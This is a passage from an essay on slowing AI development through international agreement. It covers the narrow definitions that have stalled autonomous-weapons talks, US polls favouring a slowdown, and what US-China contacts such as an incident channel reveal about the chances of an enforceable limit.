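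Definitions were also a problem. China has said that it supports a ban, but it defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly that the ban might cover nothing anyone wants to build. A weapon would qualify only if it were lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to change its own behaviour beyond what people expected.

The case weakens the argument for early engagement. Diplomats began talks when few armies had such weapons, and they were still talking when the war in Ukraine made drones central to ground combat. Both sides there began to give drones more autonomy because jamming cut the link to their pilots. Starting early didn't help much in a forum where the countries most interested in the weapons could wait. Lewis's argument for small groups therefore looks stronger, although a small group that included Russia and the United States would have faced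 the same two objections.

### What the public says

Surveys since at least 2023 have found majorities in favor of slowing AI, particularly in the United States, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Support for a pause on some AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
| University of Maryland, 2024 | About 3,600 US registered voters | Support for an international agency to oversee large AI projects | Nearly four in five for |
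| Gallup, 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | Rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or fast development with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

Rethink Priorities compared its result with YouGov polls from the same period, in which 58% to 61% supported a pause. Its own figure had a margin of error of about two points, and it attributed the gap to its more neutral wording. The Maryland researchers gave people short arguments for and against each proposal before they answered, so their respondents had at least thought about the objections.

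The AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that majorities in both parties hold that view. This weakens the claim that no American president could propose a slowdown and survive politically. But people can think AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular policy, and none of these questions described the downsides of a slowdown. A fairer test of support for an agreement with China would be to poll people after telling them that the United States would stop training larger models, that share prices might fall and that China might cheat. Support would probably be lower, though nobody knows by how much.

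Polls also don't show how much people care about AI. A voter who wants AI to slow down can still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, while a company with a hundred billion dollars in data centres will lobby on AI every day.

### Which claims of impossibility have weakened

The United States and China can talk about the dangers of AI. They did so under both Biden and Trump, in a year of disputes over chips and spying, and they agreed on a nuclear statement and an incident channel. Companies racing to develop AI have also asked for restraint, although so far they have mainly asked governments to make it possible.

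The claim that China will discuss safety only in return for chips has also weakened. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting still took place.

How much should this change anyone's estimate of a real limit? Probably not much. Governments that would never accept a limit also have good reasons to set up a hotline. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the two governments were open to some limit, that open-minded governments would agree on an incident channel 90% of the time, and that the others would do so 60% of the time. The agreement in September should then have raised the 20% to about 27%:

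(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

A joint test of inspection equipment would be more informative, because a government that had ruled out inspectors would be much less likely to agree to it.

Nothing in this record weakens the doubts about enforceable limits. Neither country has accepted any inspection of its AI, and both have avoided defining even the modest things they agreed to. The record also supports the view that the American government is unwilling to restrain its industry by treaty. The government has said so repeatedly, and its vote on the UN panel suggests that it will resist even bodies with far less power than an inspectorate.

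But there is no record of the US or China refusing a limit on frontier AI, because neither government has proposed one to the other, under Biden or Trump. China has called for a framework but hasn't offered a text that Washington could accept or reject. Three years of AI diplomacy have tested only whether the rivals would open talks and agree on general statements. People who are sure that Beijing would reject a pause, or agree to one and cheat, have to rely on the older cases and on their view of China's interests.
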